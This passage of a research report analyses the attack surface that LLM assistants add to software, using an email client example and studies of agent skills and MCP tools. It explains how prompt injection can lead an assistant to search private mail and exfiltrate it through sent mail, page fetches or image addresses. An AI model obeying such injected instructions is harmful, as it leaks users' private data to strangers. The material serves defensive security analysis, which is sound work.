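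The illustration uses only the lowest effort for each method, assuming an attacker will take the easier route. The 2007 study instead counts a method once for each combination of privilege and access rights. Under that rule, sending would count twice in Version 3, at 1.25 for the logged-in user and 5.00 for the stranger. Searching would also count twice, and the totals would be 5.00, 6.00, 12.00 and 22.00.

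### How much depends on the weights

The choice of 4 for a login is arbitrary. If it were 2, the four versions would score 7.00, 8.00, 12.50 and 20.00. Version 3's total would not change because none of its functions depends on the login any more. The starting score would be higher, so the increase would shrink from 15 to 13 points, and the old functions would account for 4 of those points instead of 6.

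If *e* is the effort value for a login, the total rises by 17 − 8/*e* from Version 0 to Version 3, and the old functions contribute 8 − 8/*e* of that. Their share is 31% when *e* is 2, 40% when it is 4 and 44% when it is 10, and it cannot exceed 47%, however large *e* is.

The damage scale affects the share less. With values of 1, 2 and 10 instead of 1, 3 and 5, the client goes from 5.00 to 27.00, and the old functions account for 9 of the 22 added points, or 41%.

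Ranking the four versions by attack surface requires no numbers. Each version keeps everything in the previous one, adds at least one function, and makes none of the old functions harder to use. Manadhata and Wing's ranking rule covers this case, and because they prove the ranking transitive, Version 3 ranks above Version 0 under any weights that respect the order of the attribute values. The order of the two FTP servers, by contrast, changed with the weights. A maker can therefore be confident that the assistant enlarged the attack surface, but has little reason to trust the claim that the surface is four times as large.

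### Data theft needs three things at once

A sum treats each function as a separate danger, but stealing data through an assistant usually takes several functions together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions: the model reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside. When all three hold, an attacker who controls the content can tell the model to find the data and send it out. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, divide such attacks into the same parts, which they call ingestion, collection and disclosure, and classify tools from public MCP servers accordingly.

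Because the attack needs one function of each kind, the number of possible routes is the product of three counts. In Version 1, the model reads one untrusted source, the open message. It cannot search anything private and has no way to send data out, so there are 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 routes.

Version 2 has two untrusted sources, mail and the shared folder, which are also its two private sources. The model still has no way to send data out, so the product is 2 × 2 × 0 = 0, even though the method sum has nearly doubled since Version 1.

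Version 3 adds web pages as a third untrusted source. Data can leave in two ways, through sent mail or page fetches, and the number of routes rises from 0 to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

Version 2 has no sending tool, but it may still leak data through its display. Many mail programs load images from remote servers, and an image's address can include text. If the client displays the model's answers in the same way, a stranger can tell the model to put private data in an image address, and the client will send that data when it loads the image. That gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 routes. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that leaked data through links and images.

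The method sum for Version 2 is 11.25 with or without remote images, unless the analyst notices the problem and raises the damage potential of the display from 1 to 5. Moving the search ahead of the model lowers the sum to 6.75, but the stranger's message and the private mail still end up in the same input, and the four routes remain.

The two measures also lead to different choices about which functions to remove. The table shows what happens to Version 3 if the maker withholds particular functions from the assistant while the user keeps the ordinary buttons.

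| Withheld from the assistant | Method sum | Untrusted × private × ways out | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.00 | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| Searching the mailbox | 17.75 | 3 × 1 × 2 | 6 |
| Reading the shared folder | 17.00 | 2 × 1 × 2 | 4 |
| Sending mail | 16.25 | 3 × 2 × 1 | 6 |
| Fetching web pages | 15.00 | 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 |
| Searching and the shared folder | 14.75 | 2 × 0 × 2 | 0 |
| Sending and fetching | 11.25 | 2 × 2 × 0 | 0 |

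Withholding web pages gives almost the same sum as withholding both private sources (15.00 and 14.75), but the first leaves four routes and the second leaves none. Removing web fetching lowers two of the three factors, because a page can bring in hostile instructions and a request can carry data out. Willison gives an extreme case, an MCP server for GitHub that combined all three conditions by itself.

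With both private sources withheld, the route count is zero, but a stranger could still have the assistant send messages in the user's name, perhaps asking a colleague to pay an invoice. The route count leaves out that danger, but the method sum includes it because sending stays at 5.00. The count of zero also depends on the summary button passing only the latest message to the model, because earlier replies in the conversation are private data.

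### How many of the routes would work

Multiplying the counts assumes that data can pass from any function to any other. Studies of agent skills have tested how often this is true. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used text patterns to label 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, with the abilities each gave an agent, such as reading files or making network requests. The paper defined ten dangerous combinations of abilities, and 651 skills contained none of them. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, 22.25% contained a dangerous combination when installed together.

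Two language models then marked 200 of these matches, and a person reviewed each one. After adjustment for how common each combination was, only 18.2% of the matches were real risks. Some of the rest came from patterns that had wrongly assigned an ability to a skill.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on some of the dangerous combinations when a user directly asked for the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the tool call in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test that varied the installed skills but not the request, the models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. They conclude that the installed skills determine which actions are possible, and the model determines whether to take them. Because the requests were direct, the results do not measure how the models would respond to instructions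 hidden in a document.

Following the data more closely removes many of the false matches. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, connect one skill's output to another's input only if the data types are compatible, the agent can see the output and supply the input, and the skills' own files contain evidence for both. They then search for paths from private or untrusted data to a forbidden action, and check that the data can travel the whole path and that a plausible task connects the steps.

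This procedure produced 612 dangerous chains from 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security review. In tests with the model GLM-5.1, 85.6% of these chains worked. Chains found by matching labels worked 16.5% of the time, and chains from a graph without the later checks worked 18.2% of the time.

These conditions reduce the email client's twelve routes if the maker restricts what the model can supply. If the fetch tool accepts only addresses from a fixed list of sites that outsiders do not control, it stops being a way out, though its pages may still contain outsiders' comments. The product then falls to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The simple product is therefore an upper limit on the routes among the functions the analyst has listed. The analyst can calculate it quickly at the design stage, before there is any code to trace. Whether the product is zero matters more than whether it is six or twelve,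 since an attacker needs only one working route.

### The probability of success

Assuming that every method has an exploitable flaw is close to what security researchers advise, for other reasons, when a function passes outside text to a model. Dehghantanha tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 ordinary requests, with five randomly chosen attacks for each. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent decided each step as it went along and 79.05% of the time when it wrote a plan first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, which the researchers attribute to those models' greater skill at following complex instructions.

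A much lower success rate would not necessarily protect an email client, because attackers can send more messages at almost no cost. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 60 has a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one message will probably block identical copies, but the attacker can reword each message. Willison notes that vendors advertise catching 95% of attacks, and calls that a failing grade in web security.

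So the assumption fits a determined attacker who can try many times, but it is less suitable for comparing defences. If the maker switches to a model that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 0.1%, the measurement stays at 20.00. Testers can measure this rate for prompt injection, unlike for ordinary bugs, so a maker could report it next to the attack surface measurement, with a warning that it applies only to the attacks they tried.

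The formula also adds the functions' scores as if each function had its own flaw. In an ordinary program, an attacker who finds a bug in the search function usually needs another bug to send mail. In Version 3, the search, send and fetch functions all share the same weakness, so one successful injection gives the attacker all three, and patching one function does not protect the others. Adding the scores tends to understate the combined danger, because access to private data and a way to send it out are worth more to an attacker together than separately.

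The theory still applies when the model's replies are random, because the formal proof depends on which sequences of actions are possible, not on how likely they are. If a model can ever produce a particular tool call, the sequence that contains it is a potential attack.

### Where the comparison becomes strained

The four versions of the client meet Manadhata and Wing's condition that only similar systems can be compared, but partly because the damage scale stops at 5. If Version 3 also let the model run any command on the user's computer, that function would act outside the client and score 5, the same as sending an email. A more realistic score of 50 would bring the total to 20 + 50 = 70, most of it from this one function. Manadhata and Wing did not expect such extreme cases among similar systems.

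Comparing the scores of two mail clients that do the same job can also be misleading. Suppose a rival client has no assistant but has 40 extra functions for importing, sorting and exporting stored mail, each available only to a logged-in user. Each function scores 3/4, so the client's total is 5.00 + 40 × 0.75 = 35.00, well above Version 3's 20.00, even though no stranger can steer any of those 40 functions by sending a message.

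The requirement of a shared environment is easier to meet. The analyst includes the model's provider and the web in the environment of all four versions, even though Version 0 never contacts them. But the provider may replace the hosted model between two releases of the client. The client's response to hostile text might then change considerably, even though its functions and scores would stay the same.

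The formal model also does not separately represent the mailbox owner, whose rights the attack uses. An analyst could represent the owner as another system in the environment that already holds the login, but the measurement would still ignore what the owner has to do for the attack to work. In Version 1, the owner must open the hostile message and press the summary button. In Version 2, a single question about something else may be enough if the search returns that message. Both count as effort 1 because effort covers only access rights.

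Treating each method as a whole also strains the measurement. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design, originally Willison's, in which one model has tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model, without tools, reads that text, and its answers go into named storage that the first model can refer to without seeing the contents. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks to have three emails summarized and the summary sent to a colleague. The first model chooses the tool and the recipient, and the program inserts the second model's summary into the message.

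A stranger can no longer redirect the message, but can still influence its wording. Outside text still reaches the send function, so on a strict reading the function is still an entry point with an effort of 1 and still scores 5.00. An analyst could score the recipient and the message text separately, but Manadhata and Wing give no rule for doing so. Costa and colleagues' labels allow finer distinctions. For example, they can record that the second model may answer only yes or no, which limits the stranger's influence to one bit of information. The drawback is that some jobs, such as completing whatever tasks are on a to-do list, require the assistant to read the text itself.

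### Whether anyone has measured a real product this way

No published study seems to have applied Manadhata and Wing's measurement to an LLM feature; searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found none. Several works use "attack surface" to mean something else or only propose a measurement. Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, an undated web page, describes the method and suggests an AI equivalent that would list dangerous capabilities and weight them by potential harm and accessibility, but it does not measure anything. *AIRQ Introduction*, from the security company Adversa AI, outlines a scoring system in which attack surface means how easily an attacker can compromise an agent, and a separate score covers the damage that could follow. Dehghantanha proposes measures taken from records of an agent's runs, such as the rate of unsafe actions, and Van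 hamme and colleagues score whole deployments with attack trees.

The most similar measure is from Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. They count the risky tools visible to a model at each step of a task and also calculate a weighted sum. A read-only tool scores 0, one that makes a reversible change scores 1, and one whose action is irreversible or externally visible scores 4. They chose 4 so that one high-risk action outweighs two medium ones. The measure has no effort term. Instead, they record whether a trusted source has authorised each risky tool, and they hide the tool from the model until one has.

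By Iyer and Babu's weights, Versions 0, 1 and 2 of the email client would all score 0, because the model can only read. Version 3 would score 8 if a web request counts as visible outside. The step to Version 2 adds 5.25 points under Manadhata and Wing's method but nothing under Iyer and Babu's. Their score also describes one moment in a task, so the same release scores low while the assistant summarises a message and higher after the user has confirmed a recipient. A maker who wants one figure for a release would have to take the highest score the assistant can reach. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their labels for individual tools do not show when a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others.

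## Whether measured attack surface tracks real vulnerabilities

Nearly all the evidence linking attack surface to vulnerabilities comes from conventional software, chiefly Windows and open-source programs written in C. Researchers have checked the measurement's assumptions against expert opinion and examined whether flaws cluster in exposed code. None of the studies below calculated Manadhata and Wing's totals for a range of products and compared them with the vulnerabilities found later.

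### Expert opinion and Microsoft's security bulletins

In their 2007 study of mail and FTP servers, Manadhata and colleagues also tested the assumptions behind the method. They surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators, 15 of whom worked at universities, on how far they agreed with each step.

| Assumption | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods are a dimension of the attack surface | 19 | 0 | 1 |
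| Channels are a dimension | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Data items are a dimension | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| The damage potential–effort ratio indicates likely use in attacks | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| A method's privilege indicates damage potential | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| A method's access rights indicate effort | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| A channel's protocol indicates damage potential | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| A channel's access rights indicate effort | 15 | 1 | 4 |
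| A data item's type indicates damage potential | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A data item's access rights indicate effort | 17 | 2 | 1 |

The answers on protocol and data type were inconclusive. The administrators who disagreed argued that the danger depends on the method that processes the data, so a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. Their view suits LLM features, where ranking files above registry entries makes little sense because plain text in any field can carry an instruction to the model.

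The researchers then read 110 security bulletins that Microsoft published between January 2004 and February 2006. Each bulletin describes a vulnerability, what an attacker needs to exploit it, and how severe Microsoft considers it on a four-level scale. Many covered several vulnerabilities or gave different ratings for different versions of Windows, so the 110 bulletins yielded 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item.

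The researchers used a regression to test whether the attributes explained the severity ratings. The coefficients imply that each extra point of privilege on the researchers' scale multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.6. Each extra point of required access rights cut those odds by about 44% for methods and 27% for channels and data items.

This supports the choice of attributes, but the test is narrow. Microsoft's ratings reflect the impact of an attack and the difficulty of carrying it out, which are nearly the same ideas as damage potential and effort, so some agreement was likely. The sample also contained only resources involved in a known vulnerability, so it cannot show that attackers favour resources with a high ratio of damage potential to effort, an assumption that only the survey tested.

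Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate their results for particular programs, such as the FTP servers, against real attacks, and they offer anecdotes instead. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could call in Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version. A similar restriction protected Windows XP and Server 2003 from another worm, Zotob. These cases address a software maker's question more directly than the regression does, because they show reduced exposure stopping unforeseen attacks. But there are only two of them, and the researchers picked them after the attacks had happened.

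### Code that appears in crash reports

The tools used in 2007 could find few indirect entry points. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) suggested finding them from crashes. When a program crashes, the system can record a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the failure. If a user's activity caused the crash, then a user can reach the code in the trace.

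The researchers applied this to Windows 8. They used crash reports from customers' machines, separating crashes in ordinary applications (user mode) from crashes in the core of the operating system (kernel mode). They also used crashes from fuzzing, in which Microsoft's testers feed a program random or malformed data. They excluded crashes caused by hardware failures, then checked how many known vulnerabilities were in the binaries (compiled program files) that appeared in the crash traces.

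| Source of crashes | Share of binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| User mode | 40.2% | 66.7% |
| Kernel mode | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| Fuzzing | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| User and kernel mode together | 48.4% | 94.6% |

The combined share of binaries cannot exceed the sum of its two parts, 47.3%, so at least one of the published figures is slightly wrong, but the error hardly affects the result. By these figures, binaries that appeared in the traces had on average about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as those that did not. Reviewers who skipped the binaries that did not appear, about half of Windows, would have missed about one in twenty known vulnerabilities.

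Half of Windows is still a lot to review, so the researchers also tried to predict which items were vulnerable, using 29 measures such as code complexity and recent change. They first trained a model on all the code, then on only the code in crash traces. The restriction raised recall, the share of vulnerable items that the model found, from 0.07 to 0.10 for binaries and from 0.02 to 0.05 for source files. Precision, the share of flagged items that were vulnerable, stayed at 0.5 for binaries and rose from 0.5 to 0.69 for files. The second model still missed about 90% of the vulnerable binaries, and its recall is slightly overstated because vulnerable code outside the traces was not counted as missed.

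Theisen and colleagues note that they studied a single product and had no complete list of its attack surface to check against. Known vulnerabilities may also be a biased measure, because they over-represent code in which people have already found flaws.

A further drawback for a software maker deciding about a new feature is that the method relies mostly on customers' crashes. Of its three sources, only fuzzing needs no customers, and fuzzing traces covered only 14.9% of the vulnerabilities. The method would also miss prompt injection, which need not cause a crash. For example, an assistant that is tricked into forwarding private mail to a stranger leaves no stack trace, because it has run as its code allows.

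### Distance from the entry points

A call graph shows which functions in a program call which others, and developers can produce one before release. *Beyond the Attack Surface* (Munaiah and Meneely, 2016) uses call graphs to give every function two scores. The first, proximity, is the average length of the shortest paths between the function and the entry points it connects to. Munaiah and Meneely calculated the same distance to exit points and to functions that make dangerous system calls. The second, risky walk, is the probability that a simulated attacker is at the function. The attacker usually starts at an entry or exit point, moves at random from function to function, and occasionally starts again. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, gives this probability.

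They tested the scores on 16 major releases of FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and seven of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They used the projects' records to identify the functions that developers had changed to fix vulnerabilities after release, 280 in FFmpeg and 1,705 in Wireshark.

Vulnerable functions were significantly closer to the entry points in 15 of the 16 FFmpeg releases and all seven Wireshark releases. The difference was mostly medium-sized in FFmpeg and large in Wireshark, but small in both when the researchers compared whole files. The random walk was also more likely to reach vulnerable functions in 13 FFmpeg releases and all seven Wireshark releases.

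Function size might explain part of this. Functions near the entry points tended to call more functions, and functions that made more calls tended to be longer. Longer functions leave more room for mistakes. Munaiah and Meneely therefore compared their prediction model with a baseline that used only a function's length and the numbers of calls into and out of it.

| Program and unit | Precision, baseline | Precision, new model | Recall, baseline | Recall, new model |
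|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg functions | 1.14% | 1.56% | 72.0% | 54.9% |
| FFmpeg files | 4.67% | 11.38% | 79.4% | 57.5% |
| Wireshark functions | 2.45% | 3.33% | 52.6% | 59.9% |
| Wireshark files | 11.47% | 18.41% | 75.7% | 52.5% |

The new model was more precise in all four cases but found fewer of the vulnerable items in three of them. In FFmpeg, about one in 64 flagged functions was vulnerable, compared with about one in 150 of all functions. This is better than chance, but a reviewer would still have to read about 1,900 lines of code for each vulnerable function, assuming functions of average length.

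The researchers also tuned the random walk on past vulnerabilities and gave extra weight to calls that lead to previously vulnerable functions. Removing that weight lowered the model's combined score for precision and recall by 2.7% in FFmpeg and 7.8% in Wireshark, but the model still beat the baseline. A newly added assistant has no past vulnerabilities to learn from, so the scores without the extra weight are a fairer guide for that case.

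Munaiah and Meneely also compared their results with the crash-trace study. Their best file-level model had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.20, while the crash-trace study had a recall of 0.05 and a precision of 0.69. They prefer the higher recall, and they object that the crash-trace method needs a product that has been in use, and possibly vulnerable, for a long time. But the figures come from different programs, and Munaiah and Meneely were comparing their own method with another team's. An independent team could test both methods on the same product.

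Distance from entry points is an appealing measure for LLM features because a new call deep in the code can shorten the path to old functions that nobody edited, as the assistant did with the email client's search and send functions. But an ordinary call graph could miss the new path. The program uses the model's output to choose which function to run, and tools that read source code handle such indirect calls poorly.

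The data from the two programs also don't show whether entry points or exit points matter more, because distances to entry points, exit points and dangerous calls were almost perfectly correlated with one another, at 0.97 or above. Data theft needs both an entry point and an exit point, so a measure for LLM features has to count them separately.

Most patches leave Manadhata and Wing's attack surface total unchanged, but a patch that adds or removes calls can change a call-graph score. According to the CPS-VO project report *Attack Surface and Defense-in-Depth Metrics* (2015), random-walk measures improved when developers fixed a vulnerability and worsened when they introduced one.

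### The part that attackers actually use

Attackers ignore most known vulnerabilities. *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (Nayak, Marino and colleagues, 2014) analyzed nearly 300 million reports of network attacks that Symantec's security software had blocked on about 6.3 million computers over four years. The study covered Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader. Attackers had exploited at most 35% of the disclosed vulnerabilities in any one of these products, and 15% across all four.

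Nayak and colleagues argue that theoretical attack surface is a poor indicator of conditions in the field, and that nobody had tested the measure there. They propose counting the exercised attack surface instead, which is the number of different vulnerabilities in a computer's installed products that attackers try to exploit in a month. For Windows and Internet Explorer, this number fell with each major release. Much of a typical computer's exercised attack surface came from installed products rather than the operating system. The researchers estimated that more than 93% of Windows and Internet Explorer users would go four years without an attack on those products, compared with half of Adobe Reader users.

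These numbers cover only attacks that Symantec's software recognised, and the reports do not show whether the computer had already received the patch. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) point out in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that the exercised surface is useful for studying past incidents, but that attackers may later target parts they have not yet attacked. A new assistant has an exercised surface of zero on the day it is released, regardless of what it can do.

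The 15% figure may not apply to LLM features either. Nayak and colleagues say some vulnerabilities went unexploited because of operating system protections, such as placing code at unpredictable memory addresses. Those protections don't stop prompt injection, which works through ordinary text.

### Defences that raise the score

Reducing the attack surface can also make a system less safe. Nayak and colleagues point out that building security mechanisms into an operating system may enlarge its attack surface. Pendleton and colleagues give the example of a user who shrinks the surface by uninstalling security software.

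Manadhata and Wing's theorem does not cover adding a security tool, because the tool also changes what happens to the data that gets in. The added exposure is still real, since a virus scanner has to open the hostile files it checks, and its own code may be flawed. Manadhata and colleagues expected buyers to consult their measurement alongside others.

The same thing would happen with an LLM feature. A filter that scans incoming messages for injected instructions also reads text from strangers, so it would score at least 1/1 on the scale used for the email client. Version 3 would go from 20 points to at least 21, even if the filter stopped most attacks. A maker that judged releases by the total alone would have a reason to leave the filter out. Reporting the attack success rate beside the total removes that incentive.

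### One term with many meanings

The studies above measure different things. One counts code that appears in crash traces, another measures distance from entry points, and a third counts the vulnerabilities attackers try to use. A good result for one measure is at best indirect support for the others.

The term is used even more loosely in the wider literature. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use it. Of these, 352 (55%) used it only in a theoretical way, and 459 (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition. The other 185 contained 48 definitions, and the reviewers sorted the 19 that others had cited into six themes. One theme covers methods, channels and data, as Manadhata and Wing's definition does. The others define the attack surface as flows of data, lists of features, the ways an attacker could do damage, the barriers that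 keep attackers out, or the vulnerabilities that users can reach.

The last of these definitions makes this section's question meaningless, because an attack surface made up of reachable vulnerabilities tracks them by definition, and a program without flaws has no attack surface. The reviewers consider the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing canonical, but advise authors to choose whichever theme fits their field and to state it.

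Even with an agreed definition, an analyst may leave things out. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) studied 810 vulnerability reports from 2016 to 2020 and 634 catalogued types of weakness, noting where each attack entered, what it targeted and how it got there. They found 254 components missing from earlier work, which covered on average only 6.7% of the components they identified in source code. The gap is smaller for Manadhata and Wing's purposes, because the list includes targets, such as a statement that copies memory, that are not ways in or out. But it also includes entry points that a quick inventory could miss, such as plug-ins, installers and chat components.

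### What a test on LLM features would need

Nobody seems to have begun testing whether the measured attack surface of LLM features tracks real vulnerabilities, because there is no known measurement of such a feature to compare with later flaws. The nearest work is by Li and colleagues, who ran the dangerous chains they had predicted from their graph of agent skills. Most of the chains worked, but this doesn't show whether products with more of them suffer more attacks.

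A direct test would start with a few dozen products that have gained assistants. Analysts would score each release before it ships, using weights fixed in advance because the choice of weights can determine the ranking. They would then record the vulnerabilities reported over the next year or two and check whether releases with larger increases in score had more vulnerabilities, or more serious ones. They would also need a simple baseline, such as the number of tools the model can call. If that number predicted the reports equally well, the weights would not improve the prediction.

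Vulnerabilities would be harder to count in an assistant than in FFmpeg, where developers had either changed a function to fix a vulnerability or not. Five reports about an assistant may describe five routes through one flaw. The number of reports also depends on how many researchers are looking, and a well-known company's assistant would probably attract more of them than an obscure rival with the same tools.

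A single software maker could avoid both problems on a smaller scale. It could build one release several times, let the assistant call a different set of functions in each build, and have the same testers attack every build for the same number of hours. If the testers did more damage in the builds with higher attack surface scores, the maker would have some reason to trust the measurement on its own product.

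## Counting what shipped tools and skills can do

Until someone tests whether an attack surface score predicts attacks on LLM features, a software maker can at least list what a release can do. Researchers have compiled such lists for thousands of published skills and MCP tools, mainly by reading files. Making the list requires neither customers nor a record of past vulnerabilities, so a maker can do it before release, for its own assistant and for the extensions customers are likely to connect.

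### What 6,309 skills can reach

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 agent skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, to measure how much of an agent's existing access each skill uses. A user installs a skill by copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for it. The skill adds no access rights, but it can direct an agent that already has the user's files, network connection and passwords.

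Each skill's profile records threat, attack surface and risk separately. Threat is evidence that the skill's author intends harm. Attack surface is the set of capabilities for which the skill's files contain evidence, such as reading files or running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Risk is the severity of the resulting exposure, scored from 0 to 10, with factors such as the agent's autonomy and memory also taken into account. A backup skill that copies every document to an outside server would have a large attack surface and a high risk, even if its author meant no harm. This attack surface is coarser than Manadhata and Wing's, because one capability can cover many entry and exit points and the profile doesn't measure an attacker's effort.

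Pandey and colleagues had a language model read every file in each skill against a security checklist, and used four fixed rules to search for warning signs such as passwords written into the code. They also checked whether the outside packages that each skill relies on exist. Then they had an agent run all but three of the skills, including those that looked harmless, in a sandbox, an isolated test environment that recorded the programs, tool calls and network traffic. Earlier studies had run only the skills that already looked suspicious.

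| Evidence in the skill's files | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Using passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

The rows overlap, and the first matters most, because a shell command can also read and write files and open network connections. The researchers found 628 skills (10%) that met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft by themselves, and 397 with access to both credentials and the network. They suggest that marketplaces review these combinations first, since both groups are small enough to read by hand. Users who install several skills may create further combinations, as Wang and colleagues found when they paired skills that were harmless individually.

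### Authority and abuse

The scan flagged 338 of the skills (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious. All of them had at least medium exposure, but 1,306 of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure showed no sign of harmful intent. Reviewers read the full text of 140 randomly chosen skills that the scan had rated benign and found no threats, which suggests that at most about 2% of the skills rated benign were threats.

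A capability count therefore measures the authority that tools and skills have, but it is little help in predicting who will abuse it. A software maker's own assistant belongs with the 1,306 skills. Nobody at the company intends harm, but a stranger's email could still exploit the assistant's access. Whether that happens depends on the attackers and on how often the model obeys them, which only experiments can measure.

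Half the skills had evidence of shell commands in their files, but in sandbox runs the researchers recorded shell use for only 518, about one in twelve. A single session uses few of a skill's capabilities. Some of the recorded activity also came from the agent, because shell use appeared in every comparison run without a skill. Both methods flagged only 978 of the 3,339 skills that at least one flagged for risk. Reading the files revealed unvetted components that the runs never used, while running the skills revealed data movement that was not obvious from the files.

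These figures come from a scanner built and run by Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors. No outside party has evaluated the scanner. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% kept the same threat verdict. The researchers also left out the most and least popular skills, and one publisher supplied 266 of those they kept, so the shares describe this sample and not the marketplaces as a whole.

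### What authors declare

Measuring what skills can do requires reading thousands of files because authors don't reliably state their skills' capabilities. The skill format has an optional field for listing tools, but it approves those tools in advance and doesn't limit the skill to them. In at least one major agent, a skill can call the listed tools without user confirmation and can still call all the others.

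Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 (13%) declared anything. Pandey and colleagues compared those declarations with what they found in the files.

| Declaration compared with the files | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Only left something out | 300 | 39% |
| Only listed something unneeded | 147 | 19% |
| Did both | 157 | 20% |

Of the declarations, 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do. Skill authors most often left out shell commands and network access. They could not declare credential access because the format has no term for it. An omission misleads a reviewer but leaves the user's confirmation prompts in place, while an unneeded entry removes prompts for a tool the skill doesn't need.

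Earlier studies found that developers of Android apps and browser extensions had the opposite habit of requesting more access than they needed. Those systems blocked any access a developer had not requested, so leaving something out broke the program, whereas nothing blocks an undeclared capability in a skill. Developers on ClawHub declared tools about twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their declarations were understatements, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

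MCP has a similar weakness. A server can attach hints to each tool, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined all 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. The destructive hint was present on 65.8%, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. One large publisher accounts for much of this pattern. In a smaller sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 325 of 1,856 tools used such hints and that 7% had descriptions with security information. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that descriptions can also differ from what the code does, and recommends that developers disclose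 outside data flows and any action that changes data. An analyst should therefore build the inventory from code and use declarations only as a cross-check.

### Counting MCP tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein also separated narrow tools, such as those for a single service, from general ones that control a whole browser or computer. From November 2024 to February 2026, action tools' share of total use rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because of general-purpose tools. Stein estimated use from downloads of 3,854 servers, which show that people installed a tool but not that an agent ever called it.

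A software maker could sort its own tools in the same way, but the categories can hide which tools send data out. Stein lists internet search as a perception tool, though a search request can carry private data out, as page fetching could in the email client. An inventory should record whether each tool sends anything outside the program, even if its purpose is to read.

The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) groups 953,172 tools into 58,915 distinct capabilities, an average of 16 tools each. A second server that sends email gives an agent little new authority, although it adds code that may have flaws. But a customer who connects a server for one function usually gets several more, since the 10,121 servers in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) offered 90,200 tools, or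 about nine per server.

Automatic searches can also miss most of what they are meant to find. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used rules to find destructive tools by their verbs, hints and descriptions. It counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A full listing of the tools in 40 sampled repositories showed that the rules had missed 83% of the destructive ones, and the paper corrected its estimates for the missed tools. A software maker that relies on keywords would need to do a similar check on a sample.

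### Whether anyone confirms the call

In the email example, user confirmation made it harder for an attacker to send email. An MCP tool can have the same protection in two places. The server that provides the tool can request confirmation, or the host (the program that runs the model) can request it before passing on the call. Yao and colleagues read the source code of servers and hosts to see how often either requests confirmation by default.

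One study drew 1,000 server repositories from the official registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server side (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Language models did most of the classification. Two people who labelled 60 of the tools independently of the models reached the same result on confirmation for 58 of them. The study also examined 41 popular open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 of these had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications.

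The researchers then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each application. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without anyone's approval. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, whose behaviour they took from documentation. It depends heavily on which applications are included, because each one requires approval for either most calls or none.

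Some server authors left out confirmation because they expected the host to prompt the user, but a server cannot check whether the host did. An analyst measuring attack surface should therefore assign the higher effort value only after finding the approval step in the release itself. If the approval depends on a customer's choice of host, the tool should keep an effort of 1.

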